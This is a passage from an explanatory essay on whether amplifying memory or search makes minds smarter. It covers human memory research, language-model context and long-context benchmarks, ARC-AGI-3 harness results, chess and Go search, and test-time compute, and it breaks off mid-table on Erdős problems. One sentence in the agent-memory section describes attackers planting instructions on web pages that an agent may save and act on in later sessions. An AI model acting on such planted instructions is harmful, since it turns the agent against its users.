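On this model, a change that improves only the specific part of memory has no effect on reasoning, even if memory and reasoning are strongly correlated. Faloon made a change of that kind when he learned to memorize digits as running times. Similarly, people with long left legs tend to have long right legs, but surgically lengthening one leg doesn't lengthen the other.

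But g is a summary of correlations, and it need not correspond to any single thing in the brain. Han van der Maas and colleagues (2006) showed that the same pattern can arise if abilities help one another to develop. With only memory and reasoning, their model settles at

memory = a + m·reasoning

reasoning = b + m·memory

where a and b are a person's separate endowments and m is the strength of the help. If a and b vary equally and independently, the correlation between memory and reasoning is 2m/(1 + m²). A correlation of 0.6 then requires m to be one third, so raising memory by three points also raises reasoning by one. This would be a case of tracking in Chalmers's sense.

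The two models therefore explain the same correlation but predict different effects from raising memory alone. If training raises working memory by 0.3 standard deviations, Spearman's model allows reasoning to stay unchanged, while the mutual-help model predicts a gain of 0.1. The later meta-analysis's confidence interval reaches 0.118, so it rules out neither prediction. The mutual-help model also describes years of childhood development, so a few weeks of training in adults may be too short to test it.

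### Does working memory limit reasoning?

The correlation between working memory and reasoning is unusually strong. Michael Kane, David Hambrick and Andrew Conway (2005) estimated it at 0.72 from 14 data sets covering more than 3,000 people, after allowing for measurement error. About half of the variation in one is therefore associated with variation in the other, though the correlation alone does not show whether either causes the other.

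Experiments provide better evidence of cause. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* describes one in which 60 people solved matrix problems like those in Raven's test while doing a second task that occupied part of their working memory. Tasks that occupied the part that controls attention made people worse at the matrix problems and accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in their scores. In a similar experiment with memory tasks instead of matrix problems, such tasks accounted for about 40 per cent. Working memory therefore affects reasoning, but reasoning also depends on many other things.

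Computer models suggest how keeping more in mind at once could improve reasoning. Patricia Carpenter, Marcel Just and Peter Shell (1990) wrote two programs that solved Raven's matrices, one performing like an average student and the other like the best students. The better program could keep track of more goals at once, which mattered most on problems that combined several rules.

These results strongly suggest that working memory matters, but they do not show that ten times as much would bring ten times the benefit. Reducing working memory can harm reasoning even if adding more does little good. Once a mind can hold everything a problem requires, any remaining mistakes must have another cause. A matrix problem involves only a handful of rules, so extra working memory would soon stop helping. It might help far more with a proof that requires considering fifty things at once, but no human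 experiment comes close to testing that.

### The benefits of forgetting

Another objection to amplifying one faculty is that minds need balance. In *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* (2011), the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argued that human cognition evolved through trade-offs, so more of an ability is not always better. Some trade-offs arise within a single task. For example, a stimulant may help people who concentrate poorly but harm those who already concentrate well, because people who are too focused stop looking for alternatives. Other trade-offs arise between tasks, where improving one ability makes another worse.

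Forgetting may be part of such a balance. John Anderson and Lael Schooler (1991) studied newspaper headlines, email messages and speech to children, and found that the longer it had been since a word or name last appeared, the less likely it was to appear again. Human forgetting follows a similar curve. Because old information fades, the facts a person is likely to need are easier to find.

Forgetting can even improve a guess. Suppose someone has to say which of two foreign cities is larger and has heard of only one. Choosing the familiar city works quite well, because people hear more about large cities. Schooler and Hertwig (2005) used a computer model of memory to show that some forgetting can help this method, since a person who recognises every city can't use recognition to choose.

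However, these benefits come from giving some memories priority over others, which doesn't require losing any, just as a library can put popular books near the entrance and keep the rest in the basement. The person who has heard of every city could guess equally well if she also remembered how often she had heard of each one.

People with HSAM show that someone can keep far more memories than usual and have normal intelligence, although AJ found it exhausting. Talbot, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Inhibitory Control Processes in Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, proposed that such people might also be unusually good at keeping unwanted memories out of mind. If so, a larger memory works well only if control over it also grows. Shereshevsky eventually gained some of this control. He tried and failed to forget old lists by writing them down and burning the paper,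 but later realised that a list would not appear if he did not want it to.

The primatologist Tetsuro Matsuzawa has proposed a more surprising trade-off. Some chimpanzees are better than untrained people at remembering where numbers briefly appeared on a screen. *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (Eppe and Oudeyer, 2021) discusses Matsuzawa's idea that the narrow human working memory may have encouraged people to develop language and other tools for combining ideas. If so, a larger working memory early in human evolution might have made us less intelligent. But the evidence that humans have the worse working memory is weak, because people who practise the number task can match the best chimpanzee. The idea also concerns how language arose, so it gives little reason to expect that an adult who already speaks would lose anything by gaining more memory.

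### When evolution's balance can be improved

Bostrom and Sandberg proposed a test for claims about balance in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009). They ask why, if a change would be an improvement, evolution has not already made it. If nobody has a good answer, the change probably has a hidden cost. They describe three kinds of good answer:

- Conditions have changed since the trait evolved, so an old cost matters less or an old benefit matters more.
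- Evolution favoured whatever left more descendants, and people may want something else.
- Evolution could not make the change, perhaps because every small step towards it would have been harmful.

Energy is their clearest example of changed conditions. A brain that used twice the usual 20 watts would need another 410 kilocalories a day. In a famine that extra need could be fatal, but in a rich country a sandwich would meet it. A larger head also once endangered the lives of mother and child at birth, but surgeons can now deliver the baby by caesarean section.

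Their test is less conclusive for memory. A scholar may value thousands of facts that would never have helped an ancestor raise children, so evolution may have given us less memory than we would choose. But if people forget mainly because memories interfere with one another, plentiful food doesn't remove the limit. An enhancement that added storage without improving retrieval would fail the test.

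Several of these drawbacks apply only to biological brains. The birth canal doesn't limit the size of an emulation, and its owner can buy more electricity. Engineers could also test an enlarged memory on a saved copy and restore the original if it went wrong, whereas every intermediate form in evolution had to survive. In a brain, new learning can disturb old memories because both use the same connections. A computer can store old records separately and keep them unchanged, although an emulation that copied the brain faithfully would have the same interference.

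Finding the right memory takes work in any mind. A person who knows 1,000 facts and wants to check whether any two of them suggest a new idea has about half a million pairs to consider. With a million facts, she has about 500 billion. Thinking a million times faster would roughly make up for the extra pairs, but it would fall far short for groups of three, whose number grows a billion-fold.

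## Language models that store far more than a person can

No person has ever had a memory thousands of times larger than normal, so human cases cannot show what one would do to a mind. Language models come closer, because training exposes them to far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. They hold information in three places:

- The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, often hundreds of billions of them. They hold what the model learned in training and normally stay fixed afterwards.
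- The context window holds the text that the model can take into account at one time, such as a conversation and the documents that came with it. A new session starts with an empty window.
- External stores are files, databases and websites. The model can search them and copy passages into its window.

Language models already store broader knowledge in their weights than any person has, but they are poor at telling what they know from what they do not. Storing more facts evidently does not guarantee that they get better at this. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures the problem with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 54 per cent correctly and had a hallucination rate of 88 per cent. That rate is the share of the remaining questions that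 the model answered wrongly instead of declining to answer, so it was wrong on about 40 per cent of all the questions and declined only 6 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 answered fewer correctly, 43 per cent, but was wrong on only 33 per cent. GPT-5.5, released in April, had the highest accuracy Artificial Analysis (2026) had recorded on the test, but other models had lower hallucination rates.

Context windows have also grown quickly. *SCOUT* (2026) lists a context window of a million tokens for Gemini 3 Pro and 256,000 for an open model in the Qwen3 family. The software company Beam AI lists 1.05 million for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026. A million tokens is about 750,000 English words. A person reading four words a second would need 52 hours to read that much. Her working memory would hold four or five items at a time, though she would remember the gist of much of what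 she had read.

External stores have no practical size limit, but they are hard to maintain. An agent (a model that carries out long tasks with software tools) must decide what to save, how to summarise it and when to discard it. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) warns that stale entries can dominate an agent's decisions. An attacker can also plant instructions on a web page, and if the agent saves them, they may change its behaviour in later sessions.

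### How attention spreads over a long text

A standard language model compares every token in its context window with every other. A text of 1,000 tokens takes about a million comparisons and a text of 1,000,000 takes about a trillion, or half as many if each token is compared only with earlier ones. A commenter on Bostrom's book guessed that human working memory also compares every item with every other.

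Faster hardware can pay for the extra comparisons, but it does not remove the competition between tokens. Each comparison produces a score, and the model turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to one. Suppose that one token is relevant and scores g points higher than each of the other n − 1. Its share is then

e^g / (e^g + n − 1)

With a lead of 10 points (g = 10), the relevant token gets 96 per cent of the attention in a text of 1,000 tokens but only 2 per cent in a text of a million. To get 96 per cent in the longer text, it would need a lead of about 17 points. Real models run many of these comparisons in parallel and in successive layers, so they can filter out irrelevant text in stages. But a long document also tends to contain more passages that resemble the relevant one, and these score nearly as high.

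### What long-context tests measure

The simplest tests require a model to find one fact hidden in a long text. Leading models now do this almost perfectly, which *SCOUT* says creates an illusion that the long-context problem is solved. In a harder version, MRCR, a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, such as for a poem on the same subject, and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 96.3 per cent on conversations of between 512,000 and a million tokens. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 73.8 per cent at that length and 91.5 per cent at half that length.

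Language models find a single passage in a long text more easily than they combine information from many. OOLONG-synth tests the harder skill by joining many short items into one document, with questions about all of them together, such as which category is most common. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that frontier models have not yet mastered this test, although they score nearly the maximum on RULER, the standard long-context test. In very long documents, a single model can lose track of the items because there are too many. The paper's remedy is to train a smaller model to manage its own context. However, on one RULER task, which involves identifying the most common words, the trained model's summaries left out information it needed, and it did worse as filler diluted those words.

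Long chains of reasoning also cause trouble. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested eight models on yes-or-no questions about facts and rules written in Prolog, a programming language for logic. All were nearly perfect when the answer took a few steps, but most declined sharply after ten, and several approached the 50 per cent expected from guessing. GPT-5.5 kept a high score up to 16 steps and declined at 20 to 22. A small, constant risk of error at each step would produce a gentler decline. With such a risk, a model that got 95 per cent right at ten steps would still get about 90 per cent at twenty.

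The texts in that experiment became longer as the reasoning became deeper, so either change could have caused the decline, even though the texts stayed well within the models' context windows. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) helps separate the two because its synthetic tasks are all 128,000 tokens long but vary in difficulty. Several leading models did well on the easier versions, but every model's performance collapsed on the harder ones, so length is not the only obstacle.

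Text length is still an obstacle. *ATLAS* (2026) compared 26 models on texts from 8,000 to a million tokens. Up to 128,000 tokens, most lost roughly the same number of points each time the text doubled in length. Beyond that, some held up and others dropped sharply. Models that write out their reasoning before answering started higher and lost a smaller share of their score. All of these tests of counting, deduction and length used models older than Astra. Astra's retrieval is near-perfect, but it may not do equally well on these tests.

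### A ten-part profile with a zero in it

None of the three stores lets a model learn from its work the way an employee does. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats this as perhaps the greatest weakness of current AI. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its framework scores ten abilities, each worth up to ten points, and is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results.

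| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The scale gives no credit for exceeding a well-educated adult. Both models already have the full two points for working memory in text, so a larger context window could not raise that score. The working memory points that GPT-5 lost were for sound, images and video.

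The storage tests check whether a model can recall such things as the topic of yesterday's conversation, a shopping list, or a new accounting format that a colleague explained earlier in the week. Both models scored zero. Hendrycks and colleagues call using huge context windows for this purpose a "capability contortion", a strength that covers for a weakness. It is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fails when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience. They make a similar criticism of searching external documents, which retrieves facts but is not the same as learning from experience.

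Learning of that kind, which researchers call continual learning, would require the weights to change while the model is in use. Simply training the model on each day's conversations is risky, because the same weights hold its old knowledge and new training can overwrite it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding a small module, such as a LoRA adapter, that keeps adjusting. An adapter leaves a matrix of weights W as it is and adds a correction:

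W′ = W + BA

Here B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 100 million weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the correction has only 160,000 numbers to train. This makes separate updates for each user practical, but developers still have to decide which experiences deserve an update and how to stop thousands of updates from interfering with one another.

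### Does the weakest part limit the whole?

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, in which the weakest components limit overall power no matter how good the others are. On this view, a vast memory for facts would add little to a mind that cannot form new memories.

A human case supports part of the argument. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could hold a conversation but formed almost no new lasting memories of facts or events. He still scored above average on intelligence tests, which take only a few hours, but he could not live independently. The loss impaired tasks that required new lasting memories and left many others unaffected, which is a weaker conclusion than the engine analogy suggests. A model with the same defect might prove a theorem in one session but be a poor choice to run a laboratory for a year.

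The scoring does not follow the engine analogy either. Reynolds (2025) objects in *From Checklists to Clusters* that equal weights let a system earn nine points for speed even if it cannot retain anything from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a model could score 90 per cent overall with zero for storage and still be severely impaired, and they recommend publishing the full profile of scores.

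*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the simple average with a family of averages that penalise weak spots to different degrees. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores as fractions, the average with exponent p is

((s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average, which gives GPT-5 its 57 per cent. With p = 1/2, the score is 49 per cent. As p approaches zero, the score does too, because a single zero makes the limiting average zero. If GPT-5 earned one point for storage, the ordinary average would rise to 58 per cent and the strictest of these averages would jump from zero to 49. Neither change seems to describe well what one point of memory would do for the model. How much the weakest ability limits the others depends on the task, and choosing a value of p cannot determine it.

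Other critics doubt that a checklist captures what is missing. The forum post *A bad definition of AGI* describes a model that made a change its user requested, then said no when asked whether the change was a good idea. The writer takes this as a sign that models lack something that most people have but nobody has yet defined. Burnell and colleagues complain that earlier frameworks, this one included, cover too little of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. Their own taxonomy lists learning and memory separately, so a system could score well for storing information and badly for acquiring skills.

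They also recommend testing a whole system, including any built-in tools, which could change the score of zero. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, Astra can keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows for details that the notes omitted. OpenAI introduced this as an experimental feature. An assistant with such records could probably say what it discussed yesterday. Examiners might disagree about whether that counts as long-term memory or as another contortion, and nobody seems to have published a judgment. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for their definition still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

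### One model, two ways of remembering

The clearest evidence that the organisation of memory matters comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it in few moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gives Astra's launch-day scores with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls what text reaches it. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and uses compaction, which summarises a long history.

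| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The well-known scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent come from different effort settings, maximum and high respectively. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap between them is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high. Greater effort mostly helped with the standard harness, although low effort did worse than none. It made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. Extra thinking may have partly made up for missing memory, since a model that has lost its earlier reasoning can work some of it out again. This would also fit the savings with the Provider Adapter, which used 49 per cent fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time on the combinations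 of game and effort level that both harnesses solved.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When they kept the reasoning and used compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

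These comparisons hold the weights fixed, but they change more than how memory is organised. Keeping the model's old reasoning also gives it more information to work with. OpenAI trains its models with that reasoning retained, so the standard harness puts them in conditions they were not trained for. The standard harness also keeps the context window fuller for much of the game, which can slightly impair performance. Bigio and Sanders report only the combined effect of their two settings, so their result does not show how much each contributed. A person who forgot her own thoughts after every move and had only brief notes would probably do badly too. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions.

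Better memory was not enough for every model. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3 per cent with both settings on, while Astra passed 96 per cent without any reasoning effort, although on a different set of games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a different kind of failure in two earlier models, which understood what a single move did but misunderstood the game as a whole. Both scored below half a per cent.

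*Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* claims that the Strands Agents harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16 per cent to 99.95. The harness let the model run commands and search files, so the gain, if it holds up, did not come from memory alone. Similarly, when ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, Astra tackled a maze game with guards by writing one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols. Programs like these store what the model has learned and also carry out part of its reasoning.

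The consultancy Forrester observes in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* that Astra's learning "dies with the run". Astra begins every game with the same weights, whereas a person who has played twenty such games brings some of that experience to the next one.

### Patel's question

In 2023 Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Deutsch, asked Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, why language models had not made a single discovery by connecting facts from different fields. The models had memorised a large part of what people have written. Patel suggested that a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that a fact from one field solves a problem in another, and would find a new medical treatment that way.

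People can make discoveries by connecting findings from separate papers. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed papers reporting that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, and others reporting that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off blood to the fingers, have unusually thick blood. Hardly anyone had read both groups of papers. He proposed fish oil as a treatment after searching the literature, without having memorised it.

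The way weights store facts may be part of the answer to Patel. Lukas Berglund and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 for the parents of celebrities, and it was right 79 per cent of the time. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for the famous child, it was right 33 per cent of the time. Models could easily reverse a statement that was in the context window. They thus seem to retrieve a fact from their weights mainly when the prompt resembles the text it came from, so they may never connect two facts that never appeared together unless someone first puts both in the context window.

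The question's premise is out of date, at least in mathematics, where models have since contributed to new results such as a tighter limit on the gaps between prime numbers. But those results are weak evidence that memory was enough. In the scores by Hendrycks and colleagues, general knowledge rose only from eight to nine between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while on-the-spot reasoning rose from zero to seven. Discoveries became common after reasoning had improved. This comparison is rough, because the knowledge score doesn't measure knowledge beyond the level of an educated adult. Later models also had better tools and more computing power for each problem.

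Drug repurposing, the search for new uses of existing medicines, is closer to what Patel had in mind. Genewein and colleagues mention systems that look for such uses through tournaments in which AI agents propose hypotheses and compete. The connections come from a search that people have organised around the models' memory.

### Lawrence's embodiment factor

A very large memory might even discourage the kind of thinking that makes connections. Lawrence's argument that people form abstractions because they can communicate so little rests on a ratio that he calls the embodiment factor:

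embodiment factor = rate of internal processing / rate of input and output

By the earlier estimates, the brain performs 10^15 operations a second and a person puts out 10 bits a second, which is about 10^14 operations per bit. An H100 chip also performs about 10^15 operations a second, but it can exchange some seven trillion bits a second with neighbouring chips, or one bit for about every 140 operations. The chip can send raw data, whereas a person has to reduce a day's experience to a few sentences, and to choose them well she needs a model of the world and of her listener.

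Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human text pick up human abstractions. Human text contains abstractions such as "momentum" and "inflation", which people made because they could not transmit every observation. A model that predicts the next word has to use these words correctly. This explains how a model could inherit existing abstractions, but it is weaker evidence that the model would form new ones, which discoveries often require.

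Limited storage may force a language model to learn general patterns instead of memorizing its training text. Meta trained the 70-billion-weight version of its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens. The weights take up roughly 140 gigabytes and the text about 60 terabytes, more than 400 times as much. No program can compress ordinary text that far without losing any of it, so the model has to rely on general patterns for most of what it predicts. A model with enough storage to hold every sentence could reproduce its training text by looking it up, which would weaken the pressure to generalize. So far, though, larger models trained on the same text have usually been better at predicting new text as well.

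Astra's notes in ARC-AGI-3 are an example of a narrow channel inside a machine. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a compact algebra for the games, using a few symbols to record the position of each control, the length of each moving part and the order of the next moves. Other models did something similar with less precision. Although the notation was a real abstraction, Astra did much better when it could also keep its earlier reasoning.

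## Game programs and reasoning models given more time to search

Chess programs became better than any human largely because faster computers let them look further ahead. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second, while a grandmaster considers perhaps a few. Search is therefore an ability that engineers have greatly amplified, with measurable results.

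### How a chess program looks ahead

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, and each of those has about 35 replies. Two moves by each player can therefore lead to about 1.5 million positions. A program scores each of these, based on factors such as which pieces remain, and then works backwards, assuming that each player always chooses the move that is best for them. Programmers call this method minimax.

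The program can skip most of the positions. Once it finds one reply that ruins a move, it doesn't need to examine the other replies. If it looks at the best moves first, this shortcut (alpha-beta pruning) cuts the 1.5 million positions to about 2,400. Looking ahead one more ply (a move by one player) then takes about six times as much work instead of 35 times.

Elo ratings measure how much the extra work helps. A player whose rating is D points higher than her opponent's can expect to score

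1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. Ken Thompson (1982), in *Computer Chess Strength*, played versions of his program Belle against one another that differed only in how far they looked ahead. Going from four plies to five added about 335 points, but going from eight to nine added only about 120. If each ply took six times the work, the gain from doubling the search fell from about 130 points to about 46.

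A million-fold increase in speed is 20 doublings. At 50 rating points per doubling, it would add 1,000 points, and the slower version of the program would score the equivalent of about one win in every 300 games. This is a huge advantage at chess, but it doesn't improve any other ability. Hutter observes that Deep Blue was perhaps the best chess player on Earth and could do nothing else.

Search works so well in chess partly because a program can use the rules to compute exactly what a move does, without waiting for anything to happen. The rules also clearly define whether a line of play succeeded. Drug developers have neither an exact simulator nor such a clear definition of success.

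### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

Go has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, and nobody had found a simple formula for scoring positions. AlphaGo Zero instead used a neural network that estimated how promising each move was and who was likely to win. The program explored the most promising moves, ran the network on the positions they led to, and used the estimates to decide where to look next. It then played the move it had explored most often.

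In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, David Silver and colleagues (2017) measured how much the search contributed. After 40 days of training, the strongest version of their program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. The same network was rated 3,055 when it played its top-ranked move without searching. The 2,130-point gap implies that the version without search should score about one point in 211,000 games, although this is an extrapolation that nobody could check by playing.

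Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network still had a rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of an earlier program that used search and beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015. The network played this well because it had learned from search during training. For each training move, the program explored 1,600 continuations, which usually produced a better choice than the network's first guess. Silver and colleagues then trained the network to predict that choice, and the improved network made the next round of searches more effective.

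*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Andy Jones, 2021) suggests that training and search can partly replace each other. Jones trained many small programs to play Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. He used boards of different sizes and varied how much the programs searched. A program with ten times as much training needed only about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well, for example examining 10 positions per move instead of 150.

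Jones also found that a program trained with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two-thirds of their games. This advantage disappeared as the programs approached perfect play.

### The ceiling on a game

No amount of search can improve on perfect play. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved that draughts ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake, so even a superintelligence could not beat a program that plays perfectly.

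Hutter applies the same reasoning to chess. A program that searched every line to the end of the game would play perfectly, but the calculation is far too large for any real computer. He thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, though probably not a perfect Go player. Chess programs can therefore keep improving for a long time, but their skill cannot increase without limit.

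Choosing a different scale can make the improvement look unlimited. Suppose perfect play scores 1 and a program scores I. On the scale 1/(1 − I), a program that improves from 0.9 to 0.99 goes from 10 to 100, and perfect play scores infinity. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, since the program is only slightly closer to perfection. But he adds that in a contest between near-perfect players, a tiny advantage might decide who wins everything.

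The measure of intelligence that Hutter developed with Legg also has a maximum, which belongs to an ideal agent that no computer can run. He doubts that people are already near this maximum but says he cannot rule it out. The limit on skill at a single game is much more restrictive, because it applies to a tiny part of what a mind can do. A chess player who keeps improving eventually has no room left to improve at chess, and cannot move on to harder problems within the game as a mathematician can within mathematics.

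### How reasoning models use more computation

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers. A language model can do only a fixed number of calculations in sequence for each token, but by writing down an intermediate result and reading it back, it can continue a calculation too long for a single step. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that, under standard assumptions, such a model can solve some problems with enough intermediate steps that it cannot solve without them.

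Developers can also have a model attempt a problem many times and select one of the answers. OpenAI's 2024 results for o1, its first reasoning model, show both approaches. On a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, the earlier GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems, while o1 solved 74 per cent with a single attempt at each. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83 per cent, and using a trained scoring model to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93 per cent.

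The increase from 12 to 74 per cent came from new training as well as longer reasoning, so it does not isolate the effect of extra time. The later increases are easier to interpret because the model stayed the same. Using roughly a thousand times as much computation raised its score by 19 percentage points.

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues compared giving a model more computation to answer a problem with using a larger model. On problems that a small model sometimes solved, extra computation could make it better than a model 14 times its size. On the hardest problems, extra computation helped very little, and a larger model was a better use of computation. The trade-off therefore depends on how hard the problem is for the model, so it is not as simple as the one Jones found in Hex.

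### One success in 300 attempts

Repeated attempts can turn a very unreliable problem solver into a reliable one. If a model has a probability p of success on each independent attempt, its probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. But somebody still has to recognise the correct answer. Picking one of the 300 at random would be right only 1 per cent of the time, and picking the most common answer would usually fail too, because some wrong answer is likely to appear more often than the right one.

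Even a small error rate in checking matters when correct answers are rare. Suppose a model answers correctly in 1 per cent of attempts, and a checker accepts every correct answer and 1 per cent of the wrong ones. On average, 300 attempts produce three correct answers and 297 wrong ones, and the checker accepts about three of the wrong ones. About half of the accepted answers are therefore wrong.

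Bradley Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found this difference between generating and recognising answers in practice. They had a model fix faults in real software, where automatic tests could check each attempt. It fixed 15.9 per cent of the faults with one attempt at each and 56 per cent with 250. On mathematics problems, a small model produced the right answer at least once for nearly every problem when it made 10,000 attempts. But without a reliable checker, choosing the most common answer or using a scoring model stopped helping after a few hundred attempts, so these methods missed right answers that the model had produced.

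The formula also assumes that every attempt at a given problem has the same chance of success, and an average over many problems can hide differences between them. A model that scores 1 per cent on a test might have a 1 per cent chance of solving each problem, or it might always solve one problem in a hundred and never solve the others. In the second case, making 300 attempts at each problem would not raise its score.

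Results on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, show a mixture of the two. *FrontierMath Tier 4*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model, on 48 of the hardest problems. The model solved six problems in each run and eight in total, so it solved four problems in both runs. If every problem had been equally likely to be solved, the two runs would have shared less than one solved problem on average.

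More attempts soon brought smaller gains. Epoch ran the ordinary GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times and, in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, ruled out the possibility that another 100 attempts would let the model solve many more problems. Even combining those runs with about 100 others, by various models and with various tools, suggested a ceiling below 70 per cent for the models of the time. The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* that by October 2026 OpenAI had saturated its existing mathematics benchmarks and was testing its models on unsolved problems instead.

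### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Extra thinking can also turn right answers into wrong ones. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which models did worse when they reasoned for longer. In one example, a person has an apple and an orange, there is a 61 per cent probability that the apple is a Red Delicious, and the model must say how many fruits the person has. The answer is two, but the longer some Claude models reasoned, the more they used the irrelevant probability in their reasoning.

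OpenAI's models of the time were better at ignoring such distractions, but were more likely to misapply a familiar solution when a question resembled a famous puzzle. In another task, models had to predict students' grades from information about their lifestyles. Some sensibly relied on hours of study at first, but gave too much weight to sleep or stress when they reasoned for longer. These tasks were designed to expose failures, so they don't show how often longer reasoning does harm in ordinary use. The models tested were from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

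A simple model shows how reconsidering an answer can make matters worse. Each time a system reconsiders, suppose it corrects a wrong answer with probability a and abandons a right one with probability b. Its accuracy then moves towards

a / (a + b)

If a is 0.10 and b is 0.05, this is 67 per cent. A system that is right 40 per cent of the time at first will improve, but one that starts at 80 per cent will fall to about 69 per cent after ten rounds. Checking therefore helps on hard questions and does harm on easy ones. Keeping the best answer found so far would prevent the decline, but the system would again need a way to recognise it.

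A chess program is less likely to have this problem because it can compare each new line of play with the best one it has found. A language model reasoning about an ordinary question can rely only on its own judgement, which may be no better on the tenth attempt than on the first.

### Sixty-eight unsolved problems

A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for proofs, as reliably as it can determine who won a chess game. A model can therefore make as many failed attempts at a proof as its budget allows without anyone having to read them.

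In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom used Lean to test five models on 68 conjectures still open in August 2026. Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician famous for posing problems, asked or popularised all of them. Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, selected the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting. Each had to be a problem whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person found it.

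Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and up to 72 hours of working time. It had no internet access, but it could use mathematical software and search 476,000 papers. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

An error in Astra's budget provides some evidence about the value of extra time. OpenAI had not yet published prices for Astra, so Adamczewski and Bloom used those of an older model, which were about half as high. Astra's unsuccessful attempts therefore cost $545 to $572 each. In that run it also solved problem 1 for $405, but the official score excludes that solution. So Astra solved two problems within $300 and three within about $550.

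Adamczewski and Bloom then made many more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different software around the model. Including the original run, these attempts cost over $220,000 and solved five problems.

| Problem | Result | Within $300 in the official run | Successes in all attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | No | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
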